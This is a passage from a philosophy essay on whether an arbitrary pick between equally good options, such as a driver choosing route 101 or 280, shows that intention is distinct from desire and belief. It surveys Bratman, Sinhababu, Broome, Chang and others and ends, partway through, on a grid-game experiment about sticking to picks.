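### Does the driver intend one route more than the other?

Dellsén and Sharadin suggest that intentions come in degrees, which gives a reason to doubt premise 3. In their example, a father firmly intends to give his daughter something for her birthday, intends less firmly that it should be a book, and less firmly still that the book should be about Winnie-the-Pooh. On their view, it is rational to intend one thing more strongly than another only if there are stronger reasons to intend it. The ass should therefore have a very strong intention to go to one bundle or the other, and equally strong intentions to go left and to go right. It can still rationally go left, because that requires only that its intention to go left is at least as strong as its intention to go right. Likewise, a rational driver could take 101 to San Francisco without ever having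 a stronger intention to take 101 than to take 280.

According to Tolvanen, the philosopher Myles Brand denied that intentions have degrees. He held that desires and beliefs vary in strength, but that people either intend something or don't.

Even if intentions do have degrees, Dellsén and Sharadin's proposal fits a driver who sets off for San Francisco and turns one way or the other at the junction, but not one who picked 101 that morning and has been watching for Page Mill Road ever since. A driver with equally strong intentions to take each route would have no more reason to watch for that turn than for the way to 280. If the driver has arranged to collect a friend who lives near 101, the driver now has a stronger reason to intend to take 101, and Dellsén and Sharadin can allow a stronger intention. Their proposal has difficulty with the period after the pick but before anything else depends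 on it.

Their principle is also about what a rational person would intend. If people in fact intend one option more strongly after an arbitrary pick, premise 3 is true of them, whether or not they are perfectly rational. How serious the objection is depends on what kind of conclusion we want the argument to support.

### Concept, psychology or rationality

The easiest conclusion to support is about the concept of intention. If a driver could intend to take 101 while their desires and beliefs stayed perfectly balanced, then "intention" doesn't simply mean a combination of desires and beliefs. For this conclusion, such a driver only has to be possible. Sinhababu could accept it, since his account is about how human intentions work, and he grants that artificial intelligences could have intentions that consist of something else.

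Bratman's conclusion is mainly about human psychology. In *Moore on Intention and Volition*, he limits his claim to planning agents, which he takes normal adult humans to be. He thinks that once we have described how intentions work in planning, we have little reason to try to reduce them to desires and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he calls his case there against the desire-belief account "only indirect", because he sketches a theory that does without the reduction and counts its plausibility as evidence. Ties are useful to him because they rule out the simplest rival explanation, that the driver intends to take 101 because of a stronger desire to take it. But a conclusion about human psychology also requires that, when actual people pick, nothing changes in their desires and beliefs that could make up the new intention. The possibility of a perfectly balanced driver is not enough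 to show this.

Mintoff starts from rationality. If coming to intend to take 101 meant judging it better without evidence, everyone who picked a route would be irrational. People who pick routes don't seem irrational, so that account is probably wrong about them. The argument supports this conclusion about psychology only if ordinary picks are as rational as they seem, which Dellsén and Sharadin would dispute for any pick that leaves a person with a stronger intention to take one of two equally good options. It also leaves room for accounts on which the driver's judgement of the routes stays the same but the driver gains a belief about which road they will take. Mintoff points out that people who reduce intentions to desires and beliefs can accept that intentions have the roles Bratman describes and hold that some combination of desires and beliefs plays those roles.

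## How desire-belief theorists explain a pick

A desire-belief theorist has to say which desires or beliefs distinguish a driver who has picked route 101 from one who is still undecided. There are four main candidates: a small change in how much the driver wants to take each road, a new desire to stop deliberating, a belief about which road the car will take, and the drawbacks of changing course. To judge them, we need a precise account of how desires and beliefs make up an intention, such as Sinhababu's.

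### How a desire becomes an intention

On this account, a person intends an outcome if they have a desire and a belief that meet three conditions:

1. The person desires the outcome.
2. The person believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the outcome more likely.
3. If the person believed that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would make them start behaving that way without further practical reasoning.

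For the driver, the outcome is travelling by 101, the situation is arriving at Page Mill Road, and the behaviour is turning right. The intention is the desire itself, and the other two conditions are what it must meet to be an intention. Sinhababu takes it to be a psychological law that human intentions are built this way, so a human driver who doesn't meet the conditions has no intention.

Whether a desire and a belief would lead to action depends on their motivational force:

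force = strength of the desire × rise in the probability of satisfying it

Suppose the driver's desire to reach San Francisco tonight has a strength of 10, and either road would raise the chance of arriving from 0 to 0.9. The force in favour of turning right for 101 is 10 × 0.9 = 9, and so is the force in favour of going on to 280. Sinhababu holds that a person acts only if the force favouring the action is greater than the force against it. Since the driver can take only one road, the force favouring each road counts against taking the other. These forces are equal, so the driver intends to get to San Francisco but has no intention about the route.

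Elsewhere, in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Sinhababu gives a rule that sounds more permissive, that people do whatever maximizes expected desire satisfaction. Both roads maximize it, so the rule is compatible with the driver taking either one but doesn't predict which. The rule also concerns what people do, while the puzzle is about the driver's state of mind hours before the turn.

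The formula also cannot represent incommensurable options, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. If Omar's two jobs pull him with exactly equal force, an extra dollar in pay for either should decide the matter, but he may stay undecided. Sinhababu could reply that force predicts what Omar would do if he had to act, and that his indecision is about which job is better.

The desire-belief theorist does not have to explain why the driver picked 101 and not 280, which the distinct-state view does not explain either. As Tolvanen notes, Bratman thought that there may be nothing in a shopper's desires, beliefs and intentions that explains which box of cereal they take, and that the explanation may lie in brain processes. Both sides can leave that question to neuroscience. They disagree about what the driver's mind contains after the pick.

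### Small changes in desire

In an example of Sinhababu's, Tanya leaves her table to buy one drink and changes her mind between vodka and tequila several times before she reaches the bar. Her desires for the two are about equally strong, so slight fluctuations, perhaps caused by something she sees on the way, are enough to replace one intention with the other. The same could be true of the driver, who would then never have been exactly undecided for long.

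In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Sinhababu (2018) suggests a mechanism in which each desire has a baseline strength, and vividly seeing or imagining the desired thing temporarily adds to it. Seeing a bottle of tequila on the bar could briefly make Tanya's desire for tequila the stronger one. He adds that only baseline strength affects what it is rational to do. So if the baselines are equal, she can choose tequila without being irrational and without judging it the better drink. This avoids the misjudgement that Mintoff objected to in accounts that equate intending with judging best.

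Fluctuations might not always break the tie. *Equal Desires and Self-Control* argues that desires of equal strength are possible any time we try to decide. It draws on Buridan's Principle, a result from computer science that a definite choice can't be guaranteed within a fixed time when the input varies continuously. But a tie that lasts a few seconds longer only delays the pick, and it is harder to explain through fluctuations why someone sticks with a pick after making it.

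Suppose the driver picks 101 at breakfast and reconsiders the route three times: when getting into the car, when stopping for petrol and at Page Mill Road. If the desires are tied except for random fluctuations, and these are independent each time, each check is like a coin toss. The chance that all three come out for 101 is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. The route the driver takes depends only on the last check, so knowing the pick at breakfast would not help predict it.

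Perhaps desires drift more slowly than that. If the road you want more at one check has a 90% chance of still being the one you want more at the next, the first pick survives all three checks 73% of the time. Sinhababu thinks that stable intentions consist of stable desires. He contrasts a hungry man, whose intention to eat three pies fades as he eats the first, with the politician Nancy Pelosi, whose intention to establish universal health care outlasted many setbacks.

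In a Buridan case, however, the difference between the two desires has to be stable, and two steady desires can still be equal. If neither changes, the tie never breaks. If a slight change is enough to break it, a slight change the other way is enough to reverse the result. The driver's desires would have to shift a little at breakfast and then hold almost still until the evening. That could happen sometimes, but it would be a strange coincidence if it happened whenever someone made a pick and kept to it.

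The other defence is that people rarely reconsider their intentions. Sinhababu thinks this needs no special explanation, because people don't constantly reconsider their beliefs or other mental states either. But on his account an intention can end without anyone reconsidering it. Tolvanen points out that the intention lasts only while the desire and belief remain strong enough to produce the action. If a song on the radio makes 280 slightly more appealing for a minute, the driver stops intending to take 101 for that minute, even without thinking about the route. The fluctuation reply treats the driver and Tanya alike, but a defender of the distinct-state view would say that the driver settled on a road at breakfast, while Tanya had not settled on a drink until she reached the bar.

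### Wanting to stop deliberating

Michael Ridge's account, from "Humean Intentions" (1998), adds a desire about deliberation. As Tolvanen sets it out, a person intends to do something if and only if:

- they desire to do it;
- they do not believe that doing it is beyond their control;
- they desire no competing action as much or more;
- they desire not to deliberate any more about whether to do it, unless new and relevant information comes to light.

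Ridge added the desire not to deliberate because Bratman had pointed out that someone can want one thing most of all and still not be settled on it. The addition isn't designed for ties, and the requirement that no competing action is desired "as much" means that a driver who likes both roads equally intends to take neither.

Ridge could relax this and require only that the driver desires no other road *more*. The driver would then meet all the conditions for 101, but also for 280, because someone who wants to stop thinking about which road to take wants to stop thinking about both, whichever one the driver picked. The driver would therefore count as intending to take each road, which is the problem Bratman raised with his two bookshops.

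Sinhababu rejects the added desire for a different reason. He thinks desires direct attention to whatever might help or hinder their satisfaction, so people who wanted not to deliberate would watch their own thoughts for signs of deliberation and look for ways to stop. This does happen when someone is short of time and tired of second-guessing themselves, but deliberation usually just ends. People with nothing better to do may not mind if it continues. On Ridge's account, a driver who would happily spend a spare hour before leaving comparing maps does not intend to take 101.

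Tolvanen adds two objections. First, the desire not to deliberate might be weaker than a desire to keep deliberating, and so settle nothing. Ridge could fix this by requiring it to be the stronger of the two. Second, his definition of desire counts people as desiring something if they would be pleased to learn that it was so. A driver might be pleased to notice that the deliberating had stopped without being at all disposed to stop it.

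Tolvanen's own, simpler suggestion is that the driver forms a new desire to take 101 in particular, while the original reasons for the two roads stay equal. If the driver wants to take 101 only as a means to reaching San Francisco, this new desire does not break the tie. Sinhababu suggests that a desire for a means has no force beyond that of the desire it comes from, and the driver has an equally good desire of that kind for 280. To break the tie, the driver must want to take 101 at least slightly for its own sake.

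According to Sinhababu, people feel displeasure at the thought of not getting what they desire. A driver who has come to want 101 for its own sake should therefore be a little disappointed to hear that it is closed, even if 280 is open and easy to reach. Some people may well feel this, since there is experimental evidence that choosing can change preferences. But a driver who takes 280 without any disappointment had still intended to take 101.

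Sinhababu's later version of the theory, in his 2017 book *Humean Nature*, gives attention a larger role. King (2018) explains in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning* that a desire motivates only once it has combined with a belief about how to satisfy it, which happens when the desire directs attention to that belief. So perhaps the driver's attention settles on 101, and the belief that 280 also leads to San Francisco no longer affects the choice. The driver would then have only one belief to act on and would not need to prefer 101. This explains a quick pick from a shelf quite well. It is less convincing over a whole day, because the driver will see signs for 280 on the way to the junction, and each sign should bring back the tie if attention is all that put 101 ahead.

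### Believing that the car will take 101

A belief can single out one road without making it more attractive. Sinhababu uses beliefs of this kind to explain why people who have one intention rarely form another that conflicts with it. His example is Mike, who believes at 8 a.m. that by noon he will intend to go to the library and will be able to get there. Mike doesn't currently want to go, but people make plans for situations they expect to be in, so he won't plan to be somewhere else at noon, just as he can't plan to issue a papal bull then if he believes he won't be Pope.

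The driver's belief about the route can also explain the choice of restaurants, and much else that Bratman says intentions do between the pick and the action. It explains the turn at the junction less well. In Sinhababu's theory, force comes from a desire and a belief about what would help to satisfy it. "I'm going to turn right" is a prediction, and it doesn't make turning right a better way to reach San Francisco, so the two forces are still equal at 9 each.

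A further desire could explain how predicting the turn leads someone to make it. The philosopher J. David Velleman thinks people desire to know what they are doing, and one way they can satisfy this desire is by doing what they expected to do. If it adds a force of 0.1 to turning right, the motivation to take 101 is stronger, at 9.1 to 9. Sinhababu can imagine aliens whose intentions always involve such a desire, but does not think human intentions do.

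King raises a different difficulty, about people who intend things they don't expect to achieve. A basketball player who shoots from half-court intends to score but does not believe the ball will go in. King asks what would stop the player from also intending something equally unlikely that conflicts with scoring. Sinhababu replies that nothing would, and that this is a strength of the theory. He imagines a player who screams while shooting, in the faint hope of provoking a strange opponent into a foul that blocks the ball but wins the game. This player intends both to score and to draw a foul that would keep the ball out, and Sinhababu thinks that is perfectly rational. Sinhababu could also hold that Bratman's video-game player intends to hit both targets, whereas Bratman concluded that the player does not intend to hit either one.

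This need not undermine the belief reply for picks. King suggests that the basketball player also intends to *try* to score, and believes he will try. A player who picks between two equally unlikely shots can believe he will attempt one of them, whatever he thinks of his chances.

A harder question is what justifies the belief. Before the pick, the evidence favours neither road, and Dellsén and Sharadin describe a common view that people can't rationally pick a belief as they can pick an action. Once the driver intends to take 101, there is plenty of evidence that the driver will. Sinhababu, following the philosopher Paul Grice, thinks people infer what they will do from the premises that they intend to do it and that they will do it if they intend to. They nearly always draw this conclusion because their desires keep their attention on the action.

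This works for ordinary plans but is circular in a Buridan case. The theorist needs the belief to explain how a driver with balanced desires can intend to take 101, but the evidence for the belief is that same intention.

One way to break the circle is for the driver to have other evidence. A driver who knows that they always end up on the first road they think of, and who has just thought of 101, can predict the route before settling on it. But such a prediction is not yet an intention, even when a strong desire goes with it. Tolvanen describes an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Alan wants to humiliate Carl at a party more than he wants to do anything incompatible with it, but he thinks this would be wrong and decides not to. Because he has resisted such urges only a quarter of the time, he believes that he will probably give in. He has the strongest desire and the matching belief,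 but it seems wrong to say that he intends to humiliate Carl. A desire-belief theorist could insist that he does, and that his decision not to was only a wish.

Alternatively, the belief may make itself true. If believing "I'll take 101" leads the driver to take it, the belief is well supported as soon as the driver has it, even though nothing supported it beforehand. The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes intentions roughly this way, as beliefs that move people to act, much as desires do. Tolvanen does not count Setiya's view as a reduction of intention to desire and belief, presumably because people form ordinary beliefs in response to evidence and can't form them at will.

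Chislenko (2016), in *Intention and Normative Belief*, treats an intention as a belief about what one ought to do. A driver facing a tie can't believe that they ought to take 101, but can reasonably believe, before choosing, that they ought to "just pick" a road. They then take one without intending that one in particular. This account fits the shopper with two cans of soup better than the driver who decided hours ahead to take 101, because "I ought to just pick" applies equally to both roads.

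### The cost of changing

Once the driver has arranged lunch with a friend who lives near 101, switching to 280 would mean cancelling. The driver no longer prefers the two roads equally, and an ordinary desire for lunch explains why the driver keeps to the plan.

Even a small disadvantage to switching can make a pick last. Suppose that at each of the driver's three route checks, the difference in force between the roads is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 in favour of 280 to 1 in favour of 101. If switching has a disadvantage of *c* in the same units, the driver leaves 101 only when 280 is ahead by more than *c*. For *c* between 0 and 1, the chance of keeping 101 is (1 + *c*)/2 at any one check and ((1 + *c*)/2)³ across all three.

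| Cost of switching | Chance of keeping 101 at one check | Chance of keeping it at all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 73% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 100% |

The penalty for switching only has to be as large as the largest fluctuation. Since each road has a force of 9, a penalty of 1 is modest, and the driver could easily overcome it if 280 turned out to be much faster. Sensible people treat their plans in roughly this way, and the explanation uses only desires and beliefs.

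This explanation works only if switching would leave the person worse off, however. Tenenbaum's *Minimalism about Intention* gives an example where it might not. Someone finds several holiday destinations equally good and settles on Paris. They wait a few days for a paycheck, then buy a nonrefundable ticket and start to prepare for the trip. After the purchase, it is obvious why they don't switch to another city. Before then, they already intend to go to Paris but could change their mind without losing anything.

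The philosopher Richard Holton, whom Tenenbaum quotes, agrees with Bratman that people save time and effort by storing a decision and acting on it later. This gives the traveller a good reason not to reopen the question. But the effort of reconsidering is not a disadvantage of switching itself. In the three-check example, avoiding that effort reduces the number of checks but leaves the odds at each check unchanged. A driver who has compared the roads again has already made the effort, so it no longer counts in favour of either road.

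The wish to save effort doesn't favour 101 either, because taking 280 without comparing the roads again would be just as easy. The driver turns right because they picked 101 at breakfast, and Holton's argument explains why it is useful to store that choice. In Holton's view, an intention stores it. A desire-belief theorist has to say that some desire or belief does.

### Explaining the settled state or renaming it

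Whenever critics name a feature of intentions that the proposed desires and beliefs lack, Ridge's general strategy is to add another desire or belief that supplies it. Tolvanen worries that this makes success too easy. If "desire" can mean any disposition to act, a desire-belief theorist can describe every feature of intention as a desire. But defenders of the distinct-state view also agree that intentions involve dispositions. They dispute which mental states lie behind those dispositions.

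Vogelmann (2021), in *Willing and Wanting*, reaches a similar conclusion by attacking the idea that desires are forces. People sometimes have two incentives to do something but act on only one. For example, someone may decide to help a friend purely for the friend's sake, knowing that helping would also serve another goal they care about. Vogelmann thinks this shows that people themselves decide what their actions are for. If desires aren't forces, "desire" in the broad sense can only mean a disposition to decide in the light of certain considerations, and the desire-belief account then relies on the capacity it was meant to replace, the capacity to decide. Sinhababu's answer to the example is that a person may have a further desire about which desire to act on, which can block the other motive if it is strong enough. So the case against forces is not decisive, but Vogelmann's warning still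 applies to any new "desire to take 101" if the only evidence for it is that the driver takes 101.

An added desire or belief explains the pick only if it behaves like other desires or beliefs. A driver with a new desire to take a road should be disappointed when it is closed. A new belief should respond to evidence, which can remove the belief while leaving the intention. Sinhababu imagines Bridget, a fidgety girl whom a wizard has convinced that if she ever intends to bounce in her chair, she will sit still and only seem to be bouncing. When a demon arrives who eats anyone not bouncing, she bounces intentionally, though she thinks there is only a 1% chance that she is bouncing. He uses the story to show that people can act intentionally without believing that they are doing what they intend. It also suggests that the belief usually results from being settled on something. The driver could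 likewise learn that they miss the turn at Page Mill Road nine times out of ten, stop believing that the car will go by 101, and still intend to take it.

Sinhababu's main argument for his account is that it is simple. It explains planning by features of desire and belief that both sides accept, without adding another state. This is an advantage when people plan to do what they most want, or when changing course would leave them worse off. The advantage is smaller for the driver between breakfast and the first phone call about lunch, who may not prefer 101, may lose nothing by switching, and may have no evidence about the route except having settled on it. The driver remembers settling on it, and this memory is an ordinary belief. But on a desire-belief account, remembering a decision moves people to act only if they also want to keep to it. If the driver turns right without that desire,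 the memory is guiding action in the way Bratman thinks only an intention does.

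## Whether an arbitrary pick gives a reason to follow through

The driver who picked route 101 at breakfast reaches Page Mill Road in the evening, remembers the decision, and takes 280 instead. Nothing new has come up, 280 is still as good as 101, and the driver arrives in San Francisco no later. Has the driver made a mistake?

The pick didn't have to make 101 a reasonable route, because it already was one. Mintoff counts an action as rational if there is at least as much reason for it as for any alternative, and when two routes are tied, both meet this standard. The pick could matter only by making the other route unreasonable. One way to do that would be to give the driver a new reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of taking 101. (Whether it also gives a reason to someone acting on the driver's behalf is a separate question.)

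Verbeek's *On the Normativity of Intentions* starts from a more ordinary lapse, in which someone decides to phone a colleague the next day and then doesn't. This seems to be a failing of some kind, not just a surprise. The simplest explanation is that the person created a reason to call by deciding to, then ignored it. Verbeek calls this explanation naive but defends a more elaborate form of it. If it is right, the driver has ignored a reason too.

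### The bootstrapping objection

Most philosophers reject the view that intending to do something creates a reason to do it because of Bratman's 1987 bootstrapping objection. If it did, people could give themselves a reason to do anything just by deciding to do it. Someone who decided to poison a rich uncle for the inheritance would then have a new reason to poison him.

In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) accepts the objection, although he thinks people need intentions to manage their lives. In one of his examples, the reasons weigh slightly against a trip to Paris, but you misjudge them and decide to go. You notice the error before you have invested anything in the decision. If deciding had given you a reason to go, that reason might outweigh the slight balance against going, in which case you ought to stick to your mistake. Broome thinks you should obviously change your mind.

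Another of Broome's examples is closer to picking. You have no reason for or against doing something, and you happen to decide to do it. If intentions were reasons, the balance of reasons would now favour doing it, so you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that a decision could have this effect, and asks how anyone could create a reason "out of nothing".

Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, replies that the usual examples involve defective intentions. Just as a tuba that has fallen down the stairs is a poor guide to how tubas sound, an intention formed from wickedness or a miscalculation may be a poor guide to what other intentions can do. In the Paris case, discovering the error is a strong reason to reopen the question. So deciding to go could have given you a reason to go, even if you are right to change your mind.

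A pick between balanced options need not involve any error, so the uncle and the trip to Paris tell us little about it. But it is still unclear how a pick could create a reason from nothing. Smith points out that states of mind often give people reasons, as wanting to take the stairs can be a reason to take them. Having promised to do something is also a reason to do it, though being able to afford something is no reason to buy it. An opponent needs to show that intending is more like being able to afford something than like promising, and Smith finds no argument for this. He is right that the objection is unproved, but this doesn't establish that picks give reasons.

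### A reason that only breaks ties

Smith thinks that when the reasons for two options balance perfectly, a reasonably careful decision makes the chosen option the one the person ought to take. He says the same could be true when there is no definite way to weigh the reasons.

Suppose picking 101 gave the driver a reason worth $5 to stay on it. If 280 then became $3 cheaper, the driver ought to stay on 101 and pay the extra $3 just because of having picked it, which is the bootstrapping problem again. A defender can avoid this by holding that the reason counts only when everything else is balanced, but then a saving of one cent on 280 would be enough to override it. The reason would be harder to override for Omar, who is choosing between the school and the research ship. If he has picked the ship and the school then offers $2,000 more, but neither option is better even so, the tie-breaker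 still favours the ship.

Smith leaves open the possibility that decisions do more than break ties. He imagines a case where 51% of the weight of reasons is against a trip to France, but a small mistake makes it look as though 50.1% is in favour. He thinks the question of whether deciding to go could then tip the balance in favour of going depends on competing intuitions.

Smith's main argument about exact ties is that deciding is a better way to break them than tossing a coin or giving up, because a person who decides takes control of their own life. But the driver who switches to 280 has also decided, and more recently. Smith says that dropping an intention means losing the reason that came with it, so once the driver intends to take 280, they no longer have that reason to take 101 and have a new one to take 280. At most, the driver went against a reason in the moment of switching, and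 a reason that lasts only as long as an intention is a weak argument against dropping that intention.

### The cost of thinking again

A second view is that picking creates no reason, but people should usually leave their decisions alone because rethinking them takes time and effort. Altner (2021) examines this view in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, using Sartre's student, whom he calls Paula. In the morning, Paula intends to join the Free French. By evening, she regrets having to leave her mother, so she reconsiders and decides to stay. The next morning, she feels she is betraying her political ideals and reconsiders again. She could go on like this until it is too late to do either.

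Paula might notice how much time she is losing and resolve not to reopen the question. But if her mother's health then gets much worse, she ought to reopen it. She could instead resolve to reconsider only if something relevant happens. Altner objects that she would then need to know what counts as relevant, and that constantly checking for it would take time too.

These are problems for someone who wants a complete theory of when to reconsider. The view is still plausible in the driver's case: he loses nothing and makes no mistake if he goes on to 280 without comparing the roads again. Paula's changes of mind are also harmless until they use up the time she needs for either plan. If she ends up neither fighting nor looking after her mother, she has done worse than she could have, and we can criticise her for that without supposing that her first decision gave her a reason to stick to it.

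### Requirements that are not reasons

Broome explains the importance of intentions by distinguishing reasons from requirements of consistency. If you intend an end, rationality requires you to intend whatever you believe is necessary for it. A man who intends to poison his uncle, and believes he must buy arsenic to do it, is inconsistent if he doesn't intend to buy any. It doesn't follow that he has a reason to buy arsenic, because he could also become consistent by giving up the murder.

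A similar requirement applies over time. On Broome's account, you must carry out an intention unless you deliberately repudiate it, and you may repudiate it without a reason. Altner quotes a later version from Broome's 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*. Under that version, if you intend to do something and nothing cancels the intention, rationality requires that at any later time you either still intend to do it or are reconsidering it. Believing that you have already done it, or that it has become impossible, also cancels the intention.

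By this standard, a driver who loses track of the plan and ends up on 280 has had a lapse, but one who thinks "I'll take 280 after all" has not. Broome applies the same idea to incommensurable values. No reason determines which option Omar should take, but once he has decided, the requirement rules out switching between the two unless he repudiates his decision, which he can do whenever he likes.

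Altner thinks this is too weak, since Paula reconsiders deliberately every time and so never violates the requirement. He proposes that people should reconsider in light of new information if and only if it would have changed their assessment when they first deliberated. The driver at Page Mill Road has learned nothing new, so should not reconsider. If 280 had become a cent cheaper, the driver should reconsider, because a cent would have settled the choice at breakfast. Even an extra $2,000 would not have settled Omar's choice, so hearing about it later gives him no reason to reconsider.

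Bratman also thinks that rationality requires intentions to be fairly stable, although an intention is not in general a further reason to do what one intends. His early defence of this, as Altner describes it, was that people benefit from a general habit of sticking to their intentions. More recently, he has appealed to self-governance, which over time involves being guided by one's own attitudes from one occasion to the next. Smith reports a related argument about means and ends. Governing yourself includes keeping your intentions coherent, so if you have reasons to govern yourself, you have reasons to be coherent. These reasons existed before the driver picked a road, so the pick didn't create them, and they support a way of living rather than route 101 in particular.

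This seems a better account of fickleness than of a single switch. People who abandoned every plan on a whim could hardly run their own lives, and Verbeek counts repeatedly reopening a question as a fault. But the driver may keep nearly every plan and have changed roads just this once. Even if the habit of sticking to picks is valuable, a departure from it isn't necessarily a mistake, particularly if nothing depends on which road the driver takes. Under Altner's rule, the single switch is a mistake, but he bases his case for the rule on dilemmas such as Paula's, in which people need some way to stop going back and forth.

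### Making a reason by committing oneself

The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that we are given some of our reasons and create others by an act of will. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), she observes that some people have most reason to work on Wall Street, others to teach or to go scuba diving. Facts about their psychology and surroundings don't seem to explain these differences fully.

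Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* begins with Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. You have no general duty to pay for strangers' theatre tickets, but if Harry is your friend or lover, you may have a reason to give him the money. Chang argues that some of these reasons come from a kind of commitment that people typically make in romantic relationships. Promising to do something gives you a reason to do it because there is already a norm that people who promise have a reason to do what they promised, but the kind of commitment Chang describes doesn't depend on such a norm.

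In "What's so Hard about Hard Choices?" (2024), Chang applies this to a choice between becoming a philosopher and becoming a lawyer. Committing to one career can give you most reason to pursue it. Omar could do the same with the ship. Commitment can do this only when a person's other reasons don't settle the choice, so he couldn't use it to justify poisoning an uncle.

This probably doesn't help the driver. A person can stand behind a career or a relationship, and choosing one partly determines what sort of person they become. Someone who takes the first road that comes to mind has settled on it, but hardly seems to have committed to it in this sense. Also, if an act of will gave Omar his reason to go to sea, we need to explain why another act of will a week later couldn't take it away.

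### How two permissible swaps can lead to a loss

There is a more concrete argument for holding people to some of their choices. Let A be Omar's school job, A+ the same job with an extra $2,000, and B the place on the ship. He prefers A+ to A, but finds B incommensurable with both.

1. Omar has A+, and someone offers him B in exchange. Neither is better, so it seems permissible to swap.
2. He now has B, and someone offers him A. Again neither is better, so it seems permissible to swap.

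He ends up with the school job and $2,000 less than if he had kept A+. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams quotes a 2005 version of this argument by Chang, who concluded that whether a person may choose either of two such options must depend on their other choices.

Williams explains the point with a simple model, in which an option's overall value is a weighted average of how well it does by two conflicting values. Suppose Omar cares about being near home, with weight *w*, and about research, with weight 1 − *w*. The school scores 10 for home and 0 for research, and the ship scores the reverse. If the extra pay adds 1 to the total, the values are:

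- A+ = 10*w* + 1
- A = 10*w*
- B = 10(1 − *w*)

Nothing settles the exact weight *w*, but suppose anything from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable. Taking B over A+ then makes sense if *w* is at most 0.45, and taking A over B makes sense if *w* is at least 0.5. Each swap makes sense at some acceptable weight, but no single weight justifies both. If Omar's first choice commits him to a weight of 0.45 or less, he can't consistently make the second swap.

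The views about picks disagree over whether Omar may leave the ship for A:

| View | May he swap B for A? |
|---|---|
| The pick gives a tie-breaking reason | No, as long as he still intends to take the ship |
| The pick gives no reason, but rethinking is costly | Yes, once he has reopened the question |
| Broome's requirement | Yes, if he deliberately repudiates his decision |
| Altner's rule about new information | No, because an offer of A would not have changed his original assessment |
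| Chang's view of commitment | No, if he has committed himself to the ship |

Bratman's emphasis on stability also counts against the swap, though how strongly depends on whether a single departure from a plan undermines self-governance.

Omar can avoid the loss without forbidding the swap from B to A. He could follow the simpler rule of never taking an option worse than one he has given up. This would stop him from accepting A after giving up A+. If he had never had the better offer, it would still let him leave the ship for the school at the original pay, since he would have lost nothing. To follow the rule, he has to remember what he turned down, but he needn't treat his decision to go to sea as a reason to go. So the sequence is good evidence that past choices can matter, but weaker evidence that people should follow through on their picks.

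Exact ties don't produce this loss. If A and B are exactly equal and A+ is better than A, then A+ is also better than B, so the first swap, from A+ to B, is a mistake. Williams gives the example of a donor who can pay by Visa or Mastercard and has no reason to prefer either. If Visa adds 0.5% to the donation, it would be mad not to use Visa, so a donor who had the bonus would never swap it for an ordinary Mastercard payment. Without the bonus, the donor could switch between the cards repeatedly and lose only time. The driver with two equally good roads is in the same position, so a series of offers like Omar's couldn't show that switching to 280 was irrational.

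### Picking an action and picking a belief

Changing a belief for no reason looks much worse than changing a choice for no reason. Most philosophers think that a hungry ass may arbitrarily pick a bundle of hay but not a belief about which bundle is bigger. Gilbert Harman took this to be an important difference between practical and theoretical reasoning.

An obvious explanation is that the ass can leave open which bundle is bigger, but will starve if it never settles which one to eat. Dellsén and Sharadin argue that we should compare beliefs with intentions rather than actions, because beliefs and intentions are both states of mind that are about something, and actions are not. An ass can't go equally to both bundles, and rationality can't require the impossible, so it must be permissible to go to one of them. But it can divide its confidence and its intentions equally between left and right,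 so on their view rationality can require it to do so.

If they are right, a driver who came to intend to take 101 more strongly than 280 had already made a mistake at breakfast. A tie-breaking reason wouldn't help, because the driver would gain it only by forming the intention and so couldn't base the intention on it.

Their main argument is about what happens when the tie ends. Suppose an ass arbitrarily intends to go left with a strength of 0.6 and right with a strength of 0.4, and then learns that the right-hand bundle has one more straw. If this raises its intention to go right by 0.1, it has responded to the new reason but is still more set on the smaller bundle. If the two intentions had started out equal, the same increase would have made it more set on the larger one.

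This is a good objection to picks that people keep no matter what they learn. It is less damaging if the stronger intention lasts only while the options are tied, so that an extra straw is enough to end it. Dellsén and Sharadin consider a principle that would have this effect, that it is irrational to intend a worse option as strongly as a better one. They reply that the best explanation of the principle is that intentions should be proportional to reasons, which would also rule out arbitrary differences. But the explanation might instead be that people need to settle some things before they act, even when the reasons are equal, and also need to notice when one option becomes better.

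Beliefs don't have to settle anything in this way, and picking a belief doesn't make it better supported. An ass that believes without evidence that the left-hand bundle is bigger should give up the belief, even if it learns nothing new, but an ass already walking to the left-hand one of two equal bundles has no such reason to turn round.

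## Experiments on how people pick and stick to a pick

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, built a computer game to find out how often real people stick to an arbitrary pick, which the imaginary cases of the driver and the ass cannot show. They conclude that intention is a mental state distinct from desire, as Bratman argued.

### Two restaurants and a push

Players used the arrow keys to move a hungry figure around a 15-by-15 grid. Two restaurants were equally far away, about ten steps on average, and the task was to reach either one in as few steps as possible. The researchers paid a small bonus for efficient play and never mentioned intentions or sticking to a choice. They warned players that the figure had a 10% chance of drifting into a neighbouring square at every step.

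Fifty students played ten rounds each. In the first nine, the drifts were random. In the tenth, the researchers arranged for a drift to occur at the player's first step towards one restaurant and away from the other, so that the figure ended up one square in the opposite direction. For example, if both restaurants were seven steps away and the player headed left, the left-hand restaurant was now eight steps away and the right-hand one six. None of the players noticed anything different about this drift.

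For comparison, the researchers ran a reward-maximizing model on the same maps. The model calculates the reward the figure can expect from each square, treating the two restaurants as equally good and favouring shorter routes, and usually makes the best move. Its calculation uses the figure's current position but not where it was heading before.

| Position after the drift | People who kept to their first restaurant | Model runs that did |
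|---|---|---|
| First restaurant farther away (arranged drift) | 35 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| First restaurant farther away (random drifts) | 12 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| Restaurants equally far (random drifts) | 30 of 41 | 26 of 52 |

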